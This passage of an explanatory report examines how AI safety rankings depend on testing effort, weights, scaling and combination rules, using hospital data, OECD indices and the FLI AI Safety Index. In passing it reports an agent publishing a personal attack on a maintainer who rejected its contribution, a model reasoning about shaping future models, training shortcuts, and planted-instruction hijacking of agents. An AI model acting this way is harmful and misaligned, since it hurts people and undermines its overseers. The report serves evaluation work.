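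CAISI made the tests equally hard by choosing the attack for each model separately. It tried 31 public methods of hijacking an agent on a separate set of cases, then used the most effective one for each model and type of attack in the final test. Using a single attack for every model would have favoured any developer that had trained against it. None of the public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. But planted instructions had succeeded against the same model in all three HarnessRisk scaffolds, so a model that resists public attacks in CAISI's scaffold may still be hijacked in another.

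In another test, CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks and plotted the success rate against the number of candidate attacks tried. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of them than the other open-weight models but fewer than the US models. The plot shows how the success rate depends on the attacker's effort, although it covers only one attacker task and one route of attack.

### Hospitals that look harder find more blood clots

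Outside planned tests, nobody controls how hard people look for failures. The best-documented example comes from hospital statistics. One public measure of quality at US hospitals has been the share of patients who develop blood clots in the deep veins or lungs after major surgery. Doctors find many of these clots only by scanning for them, so hospitals that scan more readily find more clots and appear to give worse care, an effect called surveillance bias.

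Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, looked for this bias in Medicare records of 954,926 patients who had one of 11 major operations at 2,786 hospitals. They reasoned that if the measure reflected the quality of care, hospitals that took more preventive steps should have fewer clots. Instead, hospitals that adhered better to preventive treatment had slightly higher clot rates, even after adjusting for patients' risk. The association was weak, explaining about 4% of the variation.

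The team then scored hospitals on features that suggest quality, such as size and accreditations. The top quarter gave preventive treatment more reliably than the bottom quarter (95.5% against 93.3%) but had more recorded clots, at 6.4 per 1,000 patients compared with 4.8. The results by amount of scanning point to the reason:

| Hospitals grouped by use of scans | Scans per 1,000 patients | Recorded clots per 1,000 patients, risk-adjusted |
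|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 32 | 5.0 |
| Highest quarter | 167 | 13.5 |

Clot rates rose from each of the four groups of hospitals to the next, so a patient choosing a hospital by its clot rate would have tended to avoid the ones that searched hardest for clots.

The data do not prove that scanning accounts for the whole difference. Hospitals with sicker patients have reason to scan more. Other researchers also questioned the study because it relied on billing records both to count clots and to adjust for risk. But the systematic review *Does Surveillance Bias Influence the Validity of Measures of Inpatient Complications?* identified ten articles on clots, nine of which found that more imaging went with more diagnoses.

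Grading hospitals on preventive treatment instead would not have been a simple remedy. Edwin Livingston, then deputy editor of the medical journal *JAMA*, warned that the very high rates of preventive treatment might mean that many of the patients treated were unlikely to benefit, MDedge reported. A score that rewards taking more precautions can encourage precautions that do little good.

### Incident counts and published failures

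Counts of AI incidents have the same weakness, along with a second one, because systems differ enormously in how much people use them. The number of published incidents is the product of four things:

published incidents = uses × incidents per use × share noticed × share of those published

An invented example shows why dividing by use is not enough:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 million | 5 million |
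| True incidents per million tasks | 1 | 4 |
| True incidents | 100 | 20 |
| Share noticed and published | 50% | 10% |
| Published incidents | 50 | 2 |
| Published incidents per million tasks | 0.5 | 0.4 |

System A has 25 times as many published incidents as System B, though each task is four times safer with A. Dividing by the number of tasks removes most of the distortion, but A still looks slightly worse because people find and publish a larger share of its incidents.

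It may also be unclear which entry an incident belongs to. Anthropic describes a case in which an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains a software library after he rejected its contribution. OpenClaw is a scaffold that can run many companies' models, so the incident is easy to count by scaffold, but counting it by model requires more information.

Developers that investigate their own models add to the count of known failures in those models. OpenAI has a section of its website for "misalignment reports and notices" and also published examples of an internal model that, during training, considered how its actions might shape future models. Google's figures on silent shortcuts came from its own analysis of an old training run. If a ranking counted such reports as failures, a developer could improve its position by closing a section like OpenAI's or leaving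 its old runs unexamined.

A search for failures can be uneven even when one team tests several companies' models. In summer 2026, Anthropic ran simulations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour in agents. The listed models include six of its own and one each from xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. If every model had an independent 20% chance of showing some new failure, the chance of finding at least one would be 74% in Anthropic's models and 20% in DeepSeek's. A headline that counted failures by company would therefore mostly reflect the choice of models. Reporting a rate for each model would avoid this.

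Publishing failures doesn't prove that a company's systems are safe either, since the company may have many to report. A company's silence is stronger evidence of safety if the company was likely to find and publish a serious failure. Silence lowers the odds that such a failure exists by 80% if the company had an 80% chance of finding and publishing it, but by only 5% if that chance was 5%.

For common failures, an outside auditor could search every system equally hard by reading the same number of randomly chosen conversations from each, using the same method. This would hold both the amount of use and the search effort constant. Finding failures too rare to turn up in a random sample requires a targeted search with an equal budget for every system, as in FAR.AI's ranking of models by an attacker's costs.

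## How far do the weights of a composite index decide the order?

Suppose a publisher has tested every system equally hard and has six sound results for each. To publish one ranking, it still needs a composite index, a single number made by scaling, weighting and combining several indicators. Critics usually attack the weights, because anyone can see that somebody chose them. Changing the weights can change the ranking, but so can changing how the indicators are scaled or combined, and sometimes those steps matter more.

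### From indicators to one number

The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It deals with rankings of countries, but the arithmetic is the same for AI systems. Four of its ten steps can change the order directly, and one of those four covers both weighting and combining the indicators.

The builder of an index sets some of the weights just by choosing the indicators. If an index gives equal weight to three tests of refusal and one of privacy, refusal makes up three quarters of the total weight. Two highly correlated indicators can also count the same thing twice. The OECD doesn't advise dropping one of every such pair, since two measures can be correlated and still describe different things.

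Next comes scaling, which puts the indicators on a common range. A popular method, min-max scaling, gives the lowest score 0, the highest 1 and the rest their place in between. Here is an invented example in which the scores of all entries run from 95 to 99 on the first test and from 20 to 90 on the second:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Plain mean | Mean after min-max scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 99 | 60 | 79.5 | 0.79 |
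| System B | 96 | 80 | 88.0 | 0.55 |

Scaling stretches a three-point difference on the first test until it outweighs a 20-point difference on the second. Adding a system that scores 0 on the first test removes this stretching, and B then leads by 0.91 to 0.79. Replacing scores with ranks avoids the damage from extreme values, but it discards the size of every gap between scores.

The builder of an index also has to fill in missing results. Using the average of the other results helps a developer who withheld a bad one, while using a zero penalizes a developer who never ran the test. Missing results are common in AI. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) collected seven indicators for ten models from public documents and marked 13 of the 70 values as estimates. A second table in the paper, which classifies the evidence differently, lists 27 as estimated. That table has reported values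 for only two of the ten models on resistance to 100 repeated attacks.

Builders then choose weights by treating all indicators equally, asking experts to divide 100 points among them, or deriving the weights from a statistical model. The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements" whichever method produces them, including equal weighting. Finally, builders combine the weighted scores.

### When a strength makes up for a weakness

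Most indices use the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead and, for three tests, takes the cube root. A stricter rule uses only the worst score. The three rules disagree about these two invented systems:

| Safety scores on three tests | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 30 | 70 | 62.4 | 30 |
| 65, 65, 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

The arithmetic mean lets two strong results make up for a weak one. The geometric mean does so less, and the worst-score rule does not do so at all. With 90 on two tests, the first system needs 15 on the third to match the second system's arithmetic mean, but about 34 to match its geometric mean.

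The choice between arithmetic and geometric means also changes how much an entry gains by improving. In an OECD example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. If each raises its second score by one point, the uneven country's geometric mean rises by 19% and the even one's by 4%. A developer ranked by geometric mean would have good reason to work on its worst result first.

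In a weighted arithmetic mean, the weights determine how large a gain on one component makes up for a loss on another. If bioweapons refusals have twice the weight of social bias, a two-point gain in the social bias score makes up for a one-point loss in the bioweapons score, though few people who call bioweapons "twice as important" mean that.

The geometric mean can rank systems differently depending on whether the builder uses rates of safe answers or rates of failure. The first system above fails in 10%, 10% and 70% of cases, and the second in 35% of each. The geometric means of these failure rates are 19.1% and 35%, so the first system now looks much safer, though neither system has changed. A failure rate of zero on one test would make the mean zero, however often the system failed the other tests. The arithmetic mean gives the same order either way. The worst-score rule does too, if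 the builder takes the highest failure rate, but it uses only one result, which may be poor by chance.

If the weights are meant to express importance, the OECD recommends rules that don't let a high score on one indicator make up for a low score on another. The simplest compares entries two at a time and adds up the weights of the indicators on which each one wins. By that count, 90, 90, 30 beats 65, 65, 65 by two tests to one, so the rule can still favor an entry with a terrible result. It can also produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two tests to one. Most such cycles can be broken, for example by choosing the complete order that agrees with the most pairwise results, but ten entries already have 3,628,800 possible orders. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, from voting theory, shows that no method has every property one would want.

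### Stated weights and hidden ones

Two indicators with the same stated weight can have very different influence. If the indicators are uncorrelated, the share of the final score's variance that comes from indicator *i* is

share(*i*) = *w*(*i*)² × *s*(*i*)² / [*w*(1)² × *s*(1)² + *w*(2)² × *s*(2)² + …]

where *w* is the weight and *s* the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the entries differ. With equal weights, the indicator with the widest spread has the most say.

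Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If publications have a variance of 7 and the other two a variance of 1 each, publications account for 7/9 of the variance in the final score and the other two for 1/9 each. (The paper prints 0.016 for each of the two, but its own formula gives 0.111.) Giving all three the same variance doesn't fully equalize their influence if teaching and administration are correlated. With a correlation of 0.7, each of those two explains about 66% of the variance in the final score, and publications explain 23%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because they overlap.

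Published indices have the same problem. In a 2008 ranking of universities, the ratio of teachers to students had a stated weight of 0.20 but only 0.09 of the total influence, by Paruolo and colleagues' measure. An index of sustainable societies gave two of its five parts the same weight, 2/7. Holding one fixed would have removed about two thirds of the variation in the final score, but holding the other fixed would have removed less than a tenth. Both parts tended to be high where others in the index were low, so some of their effects cancelled.

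A builder can't always fix this by choosing better weights. In four of the five indices where Paruolo and colleagues tried, no set of positive weights would have given the indicators their intended influence. The weights in the 2009 Human Development Index ranged from 11% to 33%, but they were "little more than cosmetic" because the four indicators were so strongly correlated that all had nearly the same influence.

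The spread of scores on each benchmark also affects the order in AI averages. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom and colleagues weighted five benchmarks equally. On one of them, a set of harmful requests, the nine models with listed results scored from 0.451 to 0.981. That gap alone can separate two models by 0.106 in the overall mean. A benchmark on which all models scored within 0.05 of each other could separate them by only 0.01. The team saw signs that the top models were approaching the limit of its tests, and a test on which all models score near the maximum has little effect on the order, whatever its weight.

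A measure whose scores vary widely can affect the order more than its stated weight suggests, but this isn't necessarily a fault. If the scores are failure rates for equally serious harms, a wide spread is a real difference in harm and should affect the order more. Rescaling a narrow spread to match the others may let noise decide the order, for example when all systems refuse between 99.1% and 99.4% of some kind of request. But if the narrow spread is in rare catastrophic failures, a gap of 0.3 points might matter more than a gap of 30 points in mild rudeness. Publishing both the stated weight and the actual influence of each measure would help readers see which case applies.

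### Korea's four positions

The OECD handbook tests many of these choices on one dataset, the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index. The data cover eight indicators, such as patents, royalties and university enrolment, for 23 countries. The alternative weights in the table come from experts who compared the indicators in pairs.

| Rank among 23 countries | Equal weights, arithmetic mean | Experts' weights, arithmetic mean | Equal weights, geometric mean | Equal weights, pairwise count |
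|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Korea | 5 | 2 | 16 | 9 |
| Singapore | 8 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Norway | 12 | 16 | 11 | 6 |

Korea rises to second place with the experts' weights because 46% of the total weight goes to technology exports and university enrolment, where Korea is strong. It drops to 16th with the geometric mean because it is very weak on two other indicators. Its figure for the spread of the internet was 4.8, while Finland's was 200.2.

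Across all 23 countries, the combination rule mattered more than the weights. Replacing equal weights with any of three other fixed sets moved a country by 0.8 to 1.6 places on average. Keeping the weights equal but switching to the geometric mean moved it by 3.0 places, and switching to the pairwise count moved it by 1.7. This is one index, and more extreme weights would have moved countries further. Finland stayed first under every weighting in the handbook, although it tied with the United States and Sweden when each country was given its own most favourable weights.

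### Scores that depend on the rivals

Some leaderboards avoid the scaling problem by counting wins. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) ranked models by mean win rate in *HELM Lite*, a leaderboard for general abilities. A model's win rate on a test is the share of the other models that it beats, and its final score is the average of its win rates over all tests. They thought it dubious to average measures with different meanings, and a win means the same thing on any scale. The drawback, which they acknowledged, is that a model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison.

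In this invented example, A beats B on two tests of three. Then C and D join:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Mean win rate, A and B only | Mean win rate, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 85 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 75 | – | 0.33 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 80 | – | 0.22 |

B overtakes A even though their scores have not changed. B beats both newcomers on every test, while A loses to them on the third. The plain means are still 83.3 for A and 81.7 for B.

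Without ties, ranking by mean win rate is the same as ranking by the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule that gives points for each place in each list. In an OECD example with seven indicators, four countries get 13, 12, 11 and 6 points. Removing the last-placed country reverses the order of the other three, which now get 6, 7 and 8 points respectively. A developer could exploit this by entering extra models that score just above a rival on the rival's weakest test.

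Existing models can cause the same kind of shift. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) considers a developer that trains a model specifically for one test. When that model moves up, the win rates of the models it passes fall, even though their own results are unchanged.

These reversals don't always happen. *DashArena* (2026), a benchmark of how well models build interactive data dashboards, ranked eight models by average win rate and by two statistical models of pairwise contests, and all three methods gave the same order. Weighting its topics equally swapped only two models, whose scores were too close to separate. Removing any one topic reversed at most two of the 28 pairs of models.

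*HELM Safety* uses a plain mean of scores on fixed scales, so adding a model can't reverse the order of two others. Stanford CRFM put the software behind both leaderboards into maintenance mode in June 2026, according to its *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, but other leaderboards can still choose between the two methods.

### Hospitals, countries and ESG ratings

A shift in weights disrupted the US government's star ratings for hospitals. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) grouped its measures into categories, such as mortality and safety, and gave each group a fixed weight. Within each group, a statistical model set the weights from the correlations between the measures. In the preview figures for July 2018, the dominant weight in the safety group moved from a broad measure of safety incidents to complications after hip and knee replacements. Rush University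 Medical Center in Chicago fell from five stars to three and traced the drop to this shift. CMS postponed the release, and in 2021 it replaced the model with simple averages within each group.

The statistical weights looked more objective than a committee's choice, but a small change in the data made hip and knee complications dominate the measure of hospital safety without anyone deciding that they should. An AI index that takes its weights from correlations between benchmarks would run the same risk whenever a new set of models was added.

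The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company, using an equally weighted average of their scores on ten topics. The bank ended the index in 2021 after reviews found irregular changes to the underlying data. China ranked 78th in the 2018 edition and would have ranked 85th without the changes. Trying different weights would not have revealed the changes, since every version would have used the altered data.

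The most direct estimate of how much weights matter comes from finance. ESG ratings grade companies on environmental, social and governance performance, and the agencies that issue them often disagree. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies and found correlations between their ratings of 0.38 to 0.71. They split the disagreement into differences in three things: which topics an agency includes (scope), how it measures each topic (measurement) and how much each topic counts (weight). Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%.

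Those percentages explain why separate agencies disagree. Weights may still matter within one index, where the topics and measurements are already fixed. But a reader who wants to know why two safety indices rank systems differently should probably look first at what each one tested and how. Benchmarks that share a safety label often disagree too, and changing the weights can't make one measure what another tests.

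### Tests that an index can publish

Someone building an index can check for dominance before choosing weights. One entry dominates another if it is at least as good on every indicator and better on at least one. No set of positive weights can then reverse their order, whether the index uses an arithmetic or a geometric mean. Ulurmak and Kurban's table can serve as an example. Higher is better throughout, and the last two columns are calculated from the six safety indicators for all ten models.

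| | One attack | 100 attacks | Sycophancy | Privacy | Transparency | Auditability | Equal-weight mean | Ranks that dominance allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.775 | 1–4 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.705 | 1–5 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.687 | 2–5 |
| Llama 4 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.610 | 1–6 |
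| Mistral Large 3 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.547 | 1–6 |
| Phi-4 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.428 | 9–10 |

Claude Opus 4.5 dominates Gemini 3, so no choice of weights can put Gemini 3 ahead. Dominance settles the order of 30 of the 45 pairs among the ten models, and the weights can affect only the other 15. Eight models dominate Phi-4, which therefore can't rank above ninth.

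For the unsettled pairs, the builder can change the weights step by step to find where the order flips. Llama 4 beats Claude Opus 4.5 on only one indicator, resistance to 100 attacks. If the other five indicators share the remaining weight equally, Llama 4 overtakes Gemini 3 when that indicator has 43% of the total weight, GPT-5.3 at 53% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 60%. Changing the combined share of transparency and auditability doesn't alter the order of the ten models, as long as the four behavioural tests keep equal and positive weights.

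The result of a sweep depends on which weights it includes. If all the weight not given to the 100 attacks went to transparency, where Llama 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 tie, Llama 4 would lead however little weight the attacks had. Few people would defend such an index. A builder can set a limit, for example that no indicator may count more than four times as much as another. The difference between two weighted arithmetic means is linear in the weights, so checking the extreme combinations is enough. Claude Opus 4.5 comes first under every combination within that limit, and would still do so with any limit up to about seven times.

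The table is still not a sound ranking. Ulurmak and Kurban took its values from tests with different methods and say the table is not meant to rank the models. The only indicator that could put Llama 4 first has the weakest evidence, and Llama 4's value on it is an estimate. A small error in the two attack measures could also remove Claude Opus 4.5's dominance over Gemini 3, since it leads by just 0.01 and 0.02 on them.

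The OECD recommends simulation to cover the other choices. The builder lists the reasonable options at each step, including leaving out one indicator at a time, then repeatedly draws a random combination and computes the ranking. After many runs, each entry has a range of ranks. A further analysis estimates how much of the variation comes from each choice. An entry that ranks between 2nd and 4th in 95% of the runs has a fairly secure position, while one that ranks between 3rd and 15th doesn't have a meaningful single rank. The simulation covers only the options the builder listed, and it can't detect altered data or a badly designed test.

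### For and against a single number

The case for a single number is partly practical. A buyer has to choose one product, and most people won't read a table with 37 columns. Readers who get only separate results will still combine them in their heads, with weights that nobody can check. An average over several tests can also be more reliable than any single test.

A single number also attracts attention. The OECD describes "aggregators" who value a summary figure because it interests the media and therefore policymakers. A single ranking can make headlines, which 12 separate tables rarely do, and the company in last place then has to explain its result.

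Publishing separate test results also lets companies quote only their best ones. Suppose ten companies' systems are equally safe and chance alone decides which leads each test. With six independent tests, each company has a 47% chance of leading at least one. With 12 tests, the chance is 72%, so most companies could advertise a first place. Scoring systems on a single composite fixed in advance prevents companies from choosing which result to quote.

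Opponents reply that a single score can hide a serious failure, which matters more in safety than in most fields. A system that helps with bioweapons doesn't become acceptable because it is polite and unbiased. An index also puts pressure on those it ranks, who can respond by improving, by training for the tests or, as with Doing Business, by getting the data changed. Ulurmak and Kurban argue for reporting capability, behaviour and disclosure separately, because a composite can make a difference in disclosure look like a difference in behaviour.

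The objection about hidden failures is convincing against the plain average, but less so against single-number scores in general. A builder can require a minimum score on each critical test and compute averages only for the systems that pass. A minimum of 50 would exclude the system that scored 90, 90 and 30. Somebody has to choose the minimum, and the developer of a system just below it will object, but readers can debate whether 50 is the right limit more easily than whether bias should count for 15% or 20%.

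The worry that people will quote scores selectively is a reason to publish a composite, but it doesn't justify withholding the separate scores. A hospital that uses AI for patient records can use those scores to give privacy the weight it needs. If the publisher releases only the total, the hospital has to accept the weights someone else chose.

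## What do the scorecards of AI companies rank?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes a grade for each part of its AI Safety Index as well as an overall grade. Readers can weight the parts differently and see which companies change rank.

### How the institute grades companies

The July 2026 edition groups its 37 indicators into six domains. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June, including answers to a 35-question survey. The seven reviewers each took the domains closest to their own field and graded the nine companies from A+ to F, against a fixed standard and not against the other companies. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and so on down to 0 for an F, while a plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. A domain's score is the average of its reviewers' grades, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain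 scores.

| | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | yes |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | yes |
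| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | no |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D | no |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | no |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- | no |

Most indicators concern what a company does, promises or publishes. Under Risk Assessment, for example, reviewers check whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, lets outsiders test them before release and pays people who report faults. A company with a dangerous model can do well in this section if it tested the model thoroughly. Only Current Harms is meant to cover outcomes. Four of its nine indicators are results on safety benchmarks, which often disagree with each other even when they have the same label. The other five cover protection against fine-tuning that removes safeguards, watermarking, privacy,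 safety incidents and military use.

### What one indicator is worth

Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator counts within a domain, so nobody outside the panel knows the real weights. If the indicators in each domain counted equally, the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy, one of four indicators in its domain, would make up 1/6 × 1/4, or 1/24, of the total. That is two and a half times the 1/60 for openness about system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its models), which is one of ten indicators in Information Sharing.

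On the same assumption, the four benchmarks would make up 7.4% (4/54) of the total. Five of the Information Sharing indicators record whether a company took part in a voluntary effort, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI developers or the institute's own survey. Those five would make up 8.3%, slightly more than the four benchmarks combined. Probably nobody intended this, since it results from the number of indicators in each domain.

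The reviewers' discretion lets them treat one grave failure as more important than several small strengths. But it also means that two reviewers can give a company different grades even if they agree on all the evidence. The institute acknowledges this tension. It also keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed or work out a margin of error for any score.

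### Which places depend on the weights

Anthropic's letter grades are at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, OpenAI's are at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and all three companies have better grades than the other six in every domain. If companies are ranked by letter grades, the first three places are therefore the same whatever positive weights the domains are given. The same is true of the order within 31 of the 36 pairs of companies, because one company's grades are at least as good as the other's in every domain.

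All five of the remaining pairs depend on Current Harms, the domain about outcomes. Z.ai and Alibaba get a C- there, just behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while Meta gets a D-. Meta is ahead of both Chinese companies in four other domains and tied in the fifth, with an average across those five of 1.12, against 0.48 for Alibaba and 0.34 for Z.ai. If *w* is the weight of Current Harms and the other domains share the rest equally, Alibaba passes Meta when

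*w* × (1.7 − 0.7) > (1 − *w*) × (1.12 − 0.48)

This happens when Current Harms has more than about 39% of the total weight, over twice its present 17%, and Z.ai passes Meta at about 44%. Meta's fourth place is therefore fairly secure for anyone who cares about all six domains, but not for someone who cares mainly about outcomes. Dropping Current Harms entirely would lift xAI from seventh to fifth, again going by the letter grades.

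These calculations use rounded letter grades, and the institute seems to round down. Its table gives OpenAI a C for an overall score of 2.28, only 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+, though one sentence in the same report gives it a C+. Averages of the letter grades are therefore 0.06 to 0.31 below the published scores. The published totals and the range of scores each letter allows put the threshold for both Chinese companies between about 37% and 50%, and it is impossible to tell which would pass Meta first.

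Rounding hides a difference at the top as well. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a C+ in Risk Assessment, but OpenAI leads that domain with 2.54, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, so Anthropic doesn't quite dominate OpenAI. Even so, OpenAI could come first only if Risk Assessment had at least about two thirds of the total weight. Google DeepMind could likewise be slightly ahead of OpenAI in Current Harms or Information Sharing, where their letter grades are equal. Rounding doesn't affect the lead of these three companies over the other six, because their letter grades are higher in every domain.

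Z.ai and Alibaba, in fifth and sixth place, are effectively tied. Z.ai leads by 0.01 in the published scores, but averaging the letter grades puts Alibaba ahead, 0.68 to 0.57. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them had given Alibaba a C instead of a C-, Alibaba's total would have risen by 0.3/(4 × 6), or 0.0125, enough to reverse the published order.

Some readers may distrust the ranking because of who produced it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that prominent members of its panel share its concerns. Those views may well have made the grades harsher, but the domain that critics would object to most, Existential Safety, had little effect on the order. Without it, every company would keep its place whatever the unrounded scores are, except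 that Z.ai and Alibaba might swap.

As in the study of ESG ratings, the weights are probably a smaller problem than what goes into the grades in the first place.

### The five companies that answered the survey

The five companies that answered the survey, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, hold the first five places. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. The link has several possible explanations, which have different implications for the ranking.

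Answering is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators. With equal weights, going from no credit to an A on it adds 4.0/60, or 0.07 points, to a company's overall score. This could account for Z.ai's 0.01 lead over Alibaba. It can't account for any other place in the ranking, since xAI, the next company that didn't answer, is 0.22 points behind Alibaba.

The survey answers also give the reviewers more evidence. Sixteen of the questions are about whistleblowing, as are three of the four Governance indicators. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Meta and Google DeepMind gave details in the survey or had published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline.

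More evidence doesn't always help, though. Z.ai answered and still got an F in Governance, while Alibaba didn't and got a D-.

A third possibility is that companies with better safety practices are more willing to answer. In that case, the ranking would be sound, and the survey would only have confirmed the difference in practices. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that taking part "shows that they care", though it may also show that they have the staff to fill in questionnaires.

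xAI's recent history doesn't settle the question either. It was fourth in the previous edition, when five of the eight companies answered the survey, as Fortune (2025) reported. In 2026 it failed to answer for the first time since the index began, and it fell to seventh. But the reviewers had also read reports that its chatbot, Grok, had generated sexual images of minors, and they gave xAI an F for Current Harms. The institute could separate the two effects by asking some reviewers to grade every company from public evidence alone.

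### When silence counts as failure

The institute says it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It can't verify what companies report, so it assumes that their official statements are true. It also leaves out practices that companies disclose almost nothing about, such as how they protect their models' parameters from theft, so a company that spent heavily on this protection would get no credit for it.

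The reviewers disagreed about how to interpret a lack of information. In Governance, some found little to evaluate for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported a whistleblower or retaliation at these companies. All three received an F. An F in the table can mean either that reviewers found evidence of bad practice or that they found almost no evidence of any kind.

Reviewers still have a good reason to mark down silence. Outsiders can't check a practice that a company keeps secret, and if reviewers didn't penalize secrecy, companies with bad practices would choose it. A regulator deciding which company to inspect first might reasonably start with the ones that publish least. But it would be a mistake to read the F as a finding that DeepSeek retaliates against whistleblowers, because the reviewers never claimed that.

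Disclosure doesn't guarantee a good grade, and reviewers sometimes judge a company against what it has disclosed. They considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

The reviewers also examined some subjects more closely for some companies than for others. Military use is a new indicator in this edition. The report describes at least six of the nine companies as pursuing defence work, but the reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, because of its work for the Pentagon and a reported link between its technology and an air strike on a school in Iran. Military use is one of 37 indicators, so a company can score badly on it and still come first. The contradiction that Krishan (2026) presents in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, between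 Anthropic's first place and the reported link, is therefore smaller than it looks.

### Credit for obeying the law

Chinese companies make fewer public safety pledges than American ones, partly because the Chinese state regulates them more directly. Providers of AI services in China must label generated content and pass security assessments before release, and regulators can fine them up to 5% of turnover or suspend their services. An index that counted only voluntary pledges would leave out these requirements. The institute therefore gives a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain to reviewers, who decide how much credit a company deserves for being subject to those rules.

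This can produce the opposite complaint. In its December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute wrote that such rules give Chinese firms stronger baseline accountability than their Western competitors on some indicators. By July 2026, it said that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect their regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership". If so, part of each company's score reflects Chinese regulation rather than its own work on safety.

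Whether that is a fault depends on what the score is used to claim. A rule backed by fines is at least as good as a promise for readers who want to know how likely a company is to label its output. But obeying the law is weak evidence that managers take safety seriously, so one overall score can't also serve readers who want to know which managers do.

The three Chinese companies operate under the same national rules but scored from 0.47 to 0.88, so Chinese law does not explain the differences among them. It also explains little about their grades in Risk Assessment, where all three received an F. According to the institute, China has no binding national rules that explicitly address risks from the most advanced AI.

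### Mistral's objection

Mistral publishes the parameters of its models, and it told Axios that the index penalises companies that do so. It argued that businesses using an open-weight model decide how to fine-tune and deploy it, and can add whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on the power of a few companies. eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* reported Mistral's statement that the framework does not suit its approach. Tegmark replied that the institute had contacted the company "many, many times" and received no answer to its survey.

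The objection has some merit for the indicators on fine-tuning and watermarking, because a developer has little control over either once people have downloaded its model. The effect on a score can be large. In an earlier scorecard, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence listed Meta at 48% on its safety policies and explained that the company had lost points mainly on securing model weights and preventing misuse. A company that releases its models' weights publicly can hardly do well on a criterion about securing them.

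The 2026 index has no indicator for securing weights, and the two that most clearly disadvantage open models, fine-tuning protection and watermarking, have little effect on the total score. Suppose Mistral got zero on both, and the indicators in Current Harms counted equally. An A on both would have added 2 × 4.0/54, or 0.15 points, for a total of 0.48. Mistral would still have an F but would be just ahead of DeepSeek, whose score should get the same adjustment because its models are also open-weight.

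Most of Mistral's low grades have nothing to do with open weights. A company can publish its models and still have a whistleblowing policy and test for dangerous capabilities. Mistral also signed the international commitment made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but it has not published one. Such a framework can cover open models, since Meta's includes open release among the forms of deployment it considers. Mistral's poor benchmark results are harder to judge because they describe its models without the controls that a careful customer might add.

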